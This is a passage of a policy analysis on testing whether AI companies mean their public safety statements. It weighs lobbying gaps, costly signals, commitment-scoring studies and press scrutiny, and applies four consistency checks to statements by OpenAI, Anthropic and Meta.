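In 2022, OpenAI complained that a draft clause penalised companies for looking for misuse. That complaint belongs near the third row, since a sincere company could easily have made it. OpenAI's endorsement of Californian bills that had already passed the legislature belongs near the last row.

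Observers who disagreed at the start will still disagree after the speech and the lobbying. One who began 20 percent confident that the developer was sincere will be at about 12 percent, and one who began at 80 percent will be at about 68. They can agree on the weight of the evidence, which should make each of them roughly halve the odds of sincerity.

An observer can also easily count the same evidence several times. If a developer lobbied against three duties for unrelated reasons, the chance that it is sincere would fall from 54 percent to about 9. But if all three objections came from one decision, such as resisting any duty on general-purpose models, they should count as little more than one objection, and the chance would fall only to about 35 percent.

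### Explanations other than deceit

A gap between statements may mean that a company changed its mind. If so, its private requests should change along with its speeches, and they should change after the event that supposedly persuaded it. A company that has honestly reconsidered also has little reason to hide the change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had weakened their safety policies without clear justification. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has adapted or backslid unless it publishes a log of its changes and the reasons for them. *Silent Revision* (2026) studies changes to safety policies that developers did not disclose.

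If a company's statements differ because it changed its mind, it did not lie, but its next promise is less reliable. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss this problem for governments, asking how the United States could convince rival countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Standard models of costly signals assume that the sender's character is fixed, but leaders can be replaced or change their aims, so a signal that would otherwise be credible can fail. Developers have the same difficulty when they change leaders, take on new investors or move from second place to first.

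Sometimes the two statements are about different things, as when a company calls for strict rules on future models and asks for light ones on present models. An observer can test this explanation by reading the definitions in the private document. It is weak if the exemption the company asks for would also cover its next, much more capable model, as OpenAI's would have covered GPT-4.

The company may also like a law's aim but not its wording. It should then be able to offer other wording that achieves the aim, and should support the law if lawmakers accept that wording. Anthropic partly met this test on SB 1047, because it proposed amendments and then gave the amended bill cautious support.

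People in a company also want different things, so a lobbyist may ask for an exemption that the head of safety would have opposed. In such cases, the useful evidence is who approved the message and what the company did once its leaders knew about the conflict. If the company leaves the conflict unresolved for months, it has in effect chosen to keep it.

An honest company may also protect its reputation by keeping private a reasonable but unpopular objection that would look callous in a headline. An observer can test this by asking the company to publish the objection and judging whether it is sound. A company may instead argue that deceiving officials and recruits would be foolish because it will need them for years. That argument is only as convincing as the penalty for getting caught, so the relevant evidence is how much earlier gaps hurt the company. In 2024, press exposure hurt OpenAI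 enough that it dropped its threat to former employees' shares within a week. Examples of customers or investors leaving a developer because it broke a safety pledge are harder to find.

### Four checks

An observer can first check whether a company gives every audience the same message while the facts stay the same. The best comparisons are between statements about the same model made within a few weeks of each other, since models and laws change quickly. Differences in emphasis matter less than differences in the facts stated or the action requested. However, a company can pass this check by repeating a slogan vague enough to suit everyone.

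The second test is whether the message changes when the audience or the government changes. An election is useful because it can change what officials want to hear without making any model more dangerous. The test is less clear when capabilities have jumped at about the same time, as they had before OpenAI's November 2026 campaign.

The third check is whether the message costs the company a lot compared with what it stands to gain. In *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, Kartik (2005) studied senders who can talk and also "burn" money, meaning visibly waste it. Burned money, like a political donation, costs every sender the same, so it is informative only if some senders gain more than others from being believed. Kartik proved that as the most a sender can burn shrinks towards zero, the possible outcomes approach those of cheap talk, where messages cost nothing to send. A $4 million donation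 from a company worth hundreds of billions is therefore not much more informative than a press release.

CSET distinguishes four kinds of costly signal. Senders tie their hands by making a public promise that would hurt them to break, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. They incur sunk costs at the start, for example by building testing facilities, and instalment costs later, for example by undergoing continuing verification. They also incur reducible costs at the start but can recover them over time, for example by investing in interpretable models. Reducible costs are the weakest evidence of the four, since the investment may pay for itself and an insincere developer might make it for commercial reasons.

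Patell and Guest point out that a promise that ties the sender's hands is credible only if even an aggressive sender would lose more than it gained by breaking it. If AI greatly increases what a leader can gain, a penalty that looks large today may look trivial later. For example, if a developer would lose 5 in reputation by breaking a promise to slow down, that penalty is enough to hold it to the promise while racing is worth 2, but not once racing is worth 20.

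Even a statement that is free to make can hurt the sender if it angers someone. Foster (2020), in *Strategic Symbolic Politics*, models a politician who makes an inconsequential gesture in front of two opposed groups. The groups don't know which side the politician is on, much as an observer may not know whether a developer is sincere. In Farrell and Gibbons's model, by contrast, the audiences know the sender's interests but not the state of the world. After the gesture, each of Foster's groups decides how much support to give the politician, who can redirect only part of it to aims the group opposes.

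For example, suppose the weaker group would give an ally 6 and the stronger group would give an ally 10, and that the politician can redirect half of any support. If he sides with the weaker group, he gets 6 by saying so. If he pretends to side with the stronger group, he gets 10 but can use only 5 for his own aims, so he does better by being honest. If the stronger group would give 15, he could use 7.5 by pretending, so every politician would court that group whatever he believed, and an observer would learn nothing from it.

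By this reasoning, a developer's public call for strict rules is most informative when the people it angers, such as investors who dislike regulation, are about as powerful as the people it pleases. If the Congress elected in November 2026 is very hostile to the industry, such calls will be less informative, because nearly every developer will make them. Private assurances are not informative in this way, because the people they might anger don't hear them.

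The fourth check is whether anyone outside the company can verify the statement. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes laboratories that, on their own, define safety, judge whether they have met that definition and revise their commitments, with no forum in which they must justify their decisions. That description applies to voluntary commitments, but the laws that California and the EU have begun to apply partly provide such a forum.

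The table applies the checks to statements from earlier sections.

| Statement | Same to every audience? | Steady over time? | Costly? | Verifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's call for licences, 2023 | No, it had sought lighter duties in Brussels | No, it later proposed a weaker federal role | No | Yes, by comparing documents |
| OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its computing power | Apparently | No, it later widened the purpose | Yes, if kept | Only by insiders |
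| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 | Apparently | No, it dropped the pledge in 2026 | Yes, if triggered | Partly |
| Anthropic's account of its models' breaches | No, milder to Congress than to investors | No, the later account was franker | Only the version for investors | Partly |
| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | Yes, with a different emphasis | Too early to say | Yes | Partly, with liability for a false claim |
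| Meta's objections to the Code of Practice | Yes | Yes, so far | Yes, extra compliance work | Yes |
| OpenAI's support for federal audits | Unknown | The new Congress will test it | Yes, if it becomes law | Yes, against the bill's text |

Meta does best on these checks, although it was resisting a safety measure. The checks help an observer judge whether a company means what it says, but not whether its position is good.

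### Studies of many companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turns the eight pledges of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions and scores 16 companies, including Apple, which signed in 2024. The researchers used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed 76 percent of the time. The whole team settled the rest.

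The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored 83 percent, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon and Meta 67, and Apple 13. The averages for individual pledges varied even more. On protecting model weights, the files that someone would need to steal to copy a model, companies averaged 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored nothing. (The text also gives this average as 23 percent, but the company scores it reports rule that out.)

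All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which is also advertising. Only Anthropic documented a programme to detect insiders who might steal a model. Companies seem to have more fully documented the promises that also help sales, so an observer should give them less credit for keeping those promises.

A score of zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. A company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. The scores can also be too generous. Companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for labelling such content, and Meta got credit for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, even though its encrypted messaging makes abuse harder to detect. The scores also can't show whether a company would have done the same things without making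 a promise.

Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would reach 54 percent, so the low scores aren't just a result of applying standards from older industries to a young one.

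Most of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development. Outsiders will rarely catch a company breaking a promise worded this way, so seeing no breach is weak evidence of care. A careless company would probably look the same. The study assessed what the policies promise, not how well the companies behave, and its criteria draw on earlier work by some of the same researchers.

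The simplest test is whether a company kept a promise that anyone can check. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 20 companies committed to publishing a safety framework. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published one.

In climate policy, researchers have compared companies' pledges with their lobbying. InfluenceMap, a think tank that rates companies' lobbying against the goals of the Paris Agreement, studied almost 300 large companies with net-zero or similar targets. It reported in 2023 that the lobbying of 58 percent of them put them at risk of what it called "net zero greenwash". The figure relies on InfluenceMap's own ratings, and it may not apply to companies in general because InfluenceMap concentrates on large companies that influence climate policy.

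Still, it suggests that gaps between pledges and lobbying are common. Under the assumptions in the worked example, 110 of the 175 developers that call for regulation, or 63 percent, also lobby against a specific duty. But researchers can't calculate the likelihood ratio from an overall rate like this. The rate could be the same if sincere and insincere companies lobbied equally often, in which case lobbying would not be evidence about sincerity. To estimate the ratio, researchers would have to identify the sincere companies in some other way, for example by their later conduct.

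### The press as a check

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) simulates developers and users who tend to copy whatever works best for others like them. Developers decide whether to pay extra to make their product safe. Users can adopt every product, refuse them all, or follow one of two news sources. One source investigates, charges users, and judges a developer correctly with probability q. The other is free but no better than a coin toss.

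If everyone follows the reliable source, and it is right a share q of the time, a safe developer sells to a share q of users and an unsafe one to a share 1 − q. Developing safely is therefore more profitable if (2q − 1) times the value of a sale is greater than the cost of safety. For example, if a sale is worth 10 and safety costs 4, the source has to be right more than 70 percent of the time. In the simulations, safe development did not spread when reporting was too unreliable, or when either reporting or safety cost too much.

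The payoffs also suggest that press scrutiny can undermine itself. Once nearly every developer is safe, users do best by adopting everything without paying for reporting, which lets careless developers gain users.

Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add regulators to a similar model and let commentators investigate either the regulators or the developers. They also had language models play the roles. They conclude that good governance depends on managing the costs and incentives of high-quality commentary. Both papers describe what could happen under their assumptions and contain no data on real companies. Neither model accounts for journalists publishing too late, as happened with OpenAI's white paper on the AI Act.

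### Gaps that nobody sees

Outsiders see only the gaps that leaks, lawsuits, journalists or information requests reveal. If private lobbying has a 10 percent chance of becoming public, then under the assumptions of the worked example, 96 percent of sincere developers and 91 percent of insincere ones would have no visible lobbying against the duty. An observer who has heard of none should raise their estimate that a developer is sincere only from 54 to 56 percent. If companies had to publish all their lobbying papers and these showed no lobbying against the duty, the estimate would rise to 88 percent, as much as it did when a developer backed a costly duty.

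Searching hard for contradictions creates the opposite problem. Suppose a company has sent officials 50 papers, and each has a 5 percent chance of seeming to contradict its public position if the company is sincere and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. Someone who reads all 50 would find at least one apparent contradiction for 92 percent of sincere companies and practically all insincere ones. Finding one therefore lowers the chance that the company is sincere only from 54 to 52 percent. An apparent contradiction in a single paper picked at random would lower it to 23 percent. Journalists rarely report how many consistent documents they read before finding the one they quote.

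Gaps are also easier to see at some companies than at others. The European Commission has to answer requests for documents, but the American freedom-of-information law does not cover Congress, so a developer that lobbies mainly in Washington leaves fewer papers for outsiders to find. Staff who feel safe talking to reporters will expose more of their employer's gaps than staff who are afraid to. A count of known gaps can therefore make a relatively open company look worse than a secretive one.
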